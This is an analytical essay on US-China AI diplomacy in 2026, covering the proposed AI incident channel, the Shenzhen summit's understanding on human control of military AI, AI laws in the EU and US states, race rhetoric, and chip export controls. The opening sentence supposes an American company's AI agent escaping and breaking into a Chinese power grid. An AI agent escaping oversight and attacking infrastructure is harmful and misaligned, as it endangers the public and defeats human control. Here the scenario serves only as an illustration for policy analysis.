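When Xi's visit ended, the governments announced that they would continue the dialogue and set up a channel for AI incidents. The channel could prevent a dangerous mistake if, for example, an American company's agent escaped and broke into a Chinese power grid, and Beijing needed to find out whether Washington had ordered the attack.

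Setting up a useful channel is harder than announcing one. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on which were serious enough to pass on. Public statements in mid-November still left out who would staff the channel and what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

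Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Before the meeting, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports. Afterwards, Bessent announced that the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI should not act autonomously in major military actions. Trump said he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" but gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026).

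VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* points out that no written statement from the talks mentions the military agreement. China's account mentions keeping AI under human control but names no limits on weapons, according to volny.centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In 2024, Xi and Biden agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of the new agreement covers many more operations than the 2024 agreement, but it is unclear whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the operation as a whole.

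The next formal dialogue was due on 27 November, according to United Daily News' *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. Neither government appears to have published a result by early December. The autumn talks had therefore produced a plan for a hotline, a spoken understanding about military AI and a promise of guardrails.

None of this required either country to give up part of a lead. Bessent said the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition" and that the United States had to stay ahead (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). Competing countries have no reason to refuse precautions that don't put them at a disadvantage, so the incident channel is weak evidence against Harris's argument.

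Requiring a person to approve each strike, however, could slow an army down. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council told VOA that China's armed forces want AI to speed up their decisions so that they can act before an enemy does. If the United States and China kept their promise of human control even when it slowed them down, that would be real evidence of restraint, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither has explained how anyone would check.

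Analysts expect little more for now. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution calls an AI arms-control treaty "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official quoted by VOA, thinks China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which makes cooperation harder.

### Laws that bind every developer

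A government can also reduce competitive pressure among companies within its borders by holding them all to the same rule, as the FDA did with Covid-19 vaccines. Several governments have passed such laws while talking about a race to build AI.

| Law | Takes effect | Main duties for the largest developers |
|---|---|---|
| EU rules for general-purpose AI | August 2025 | Assess and reduce serious risks |
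| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Duties similar to California's |

American legislators also refused to remove such laws for the sake of the race. In July 2025 the Senate considered a provision in a budget bill that would have stopped states from regulating AI for years. Supporters argued that 50 sets of rules would help China, but senators voted 99 to 1 to take the provision out. The vote shows that arguments about the race can fail to persuade legislators. It doesn't show that senators thought the race was unimportant, because many had other concerns, such as child safety and the rights of states.

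These laws mostly require paperwork and testing. None includes anything like the waiting period for new models that Amodei wants. They are good evidence that governments will regulate during a race, but they don't show whether governments would accept a long delay.

The European Union has since postponed a different set of rules, for "high-risk" uses of AI. Companies using AI in areas such as hiring and credit were due to comply from August 2026 and now have until December 2027. The deadline for AI built into regulated products such as lifts moved from August 2027 to August 2028.

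The European Commission gave competitiveness as only part of its reason for the delay. It proposed the delay in November 2025 in a package that it said would simplify digital rules and help European businesses compete. But it said the delay itself was needed because the technical standards companies relied on were late and some countries had not yet appointed regulators. Both were true, and either might have forced a delay even if Europe had no competitors.

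The EU's decision to postpone some of its AI rules is much better evidence of concern about the cost of regulation than of a European race for superintelligence. The postponed rules cover how companies use AI, and the EU left its requirements for the most powerful models in place. The idea of a race was still present, since Commission president Ursula von der Leyen said in February 2025 that global leadership in AI was "still up for grabs".

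### Can talk of a race create one?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI as a race is dangerous even if nobody is racing yet. Once people think in terms of winning, speed seems more important than discussing what to build, and anyone who asks for caution seems to be helping the other side. A rival that hears this language may conclude it has to compete. A real race then adds pressure to neglect safety and raises the risk of conflict. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh wanted researchers to describe AI as a shared project instead.

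Something similar happened with nuclear missiles. In the late 1950s American politicians warned of a "missile gap" in the Soviet Union's favour. By 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Americans were ahead, but they still built about a thousand new long-range missiles, and the Soviet Union expanded its own force.

In AI, the clearest support for the argument is Guo's response to the calls for pacing. Amodei proposed a slowdown that would eventually include China, but he also described a Chinese lead as a grave danger, and Beijing responded more to the threat than to the offer. His warning may well have been sincere, and he needed to persuade Americans who worry about China, but the language that made a slowdown acceptable in Washington also made Beijing suspicious of it.

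Trump's vocabulary may make this worse. His administration now calls all AI "super intelligence", and after the Shenzhen summit he told reporters that "whoever wins SI wins". Using one term for all AI makes a claim about a hypothetical decisive technology sound as if it also applied to chatbots and factory software. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, China's foreign ministry said it respected the American wording. Its own version of the September agreement still called the talks an "AI Dialogue", as quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

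It is much harder to show that talk started the race. In 2017, eight years before the White House published its plan to win the race, China announced that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. American fears were partly a response to that announcement. The United States has restricted China's access to advanced chips since 2022, which would give Beijing a reason to compete even if American officials never mentioned a race. The hostile language of September 2026 didn't stop the talks that began that month. The record supports Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh's warning that race talk damages trust, but it doesn't show that changing the language would end the competition.

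### Using chip controls to buy time

Some supporters of export controls want to lengthen the American lead so that the United States can use part of it to work on safety. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and halves its pace for safety work while China continues at full speed. China would catch up in 12 months. If a chip shortage also cut China's pace by a quarter, catching up would take 24 months.

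Critics reply that the controls make China more hostile and more determined to be independent. This could cancel the benefit. In the Armstrong model with full information, for example, if a leader's advantage grows from 0.3 to 0.4 while enmity rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the leader's safety falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

The US government tightened its controls again on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit. The new measures also cover overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Around the same time, the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI technology from hostile countries, according to 經濟通's *【ＡＩ】美與9國構建AI供應鏈安全框架* (2026). A Chinese spokeswoman objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI (Zeng, *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*, 2026).

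The summit went ahead anyway. Australia, which had signed the American declaration, also agreed that month to hold its own dialogue with China on AI safety and governance, according to United Daily News. Export controls have probably hardened the rivalry, but they have not prevented talks.

There is less sign that Washington intends to use its lead to be more cautious. Bessent argues that American laboratories must stay at the frontier because their models are the best defence against attacks that use Chinese ones. That reasoning has no obvious end point, and Qian found that nobody she asked in Washington could say how large a lead would be enough. Chan, however, thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gave him more freedom to approve the talks. This is some evidence for the argument that controls allow more caution by protecting the lead, though talks are only a small step.

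Export controls may also have pushed China towards a harder technology. Chinese companies can apply to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, which would be much quicker than developing equivalents at home. Yet Bessent says they have ordered few while they try to build their own, and he thinks they are many years behind. He has an interest in saying the policy works, and smuggled chips could also explain some of the weak demand. But the Financial Times reported in September 2025 that China's internet regulator had told large companies to stop buying a chip Nvidia made specially for them. A government that expects a long contest has good reason to choose the harder option if the easiest one means depending on a rival that can cut off supplies at any time.
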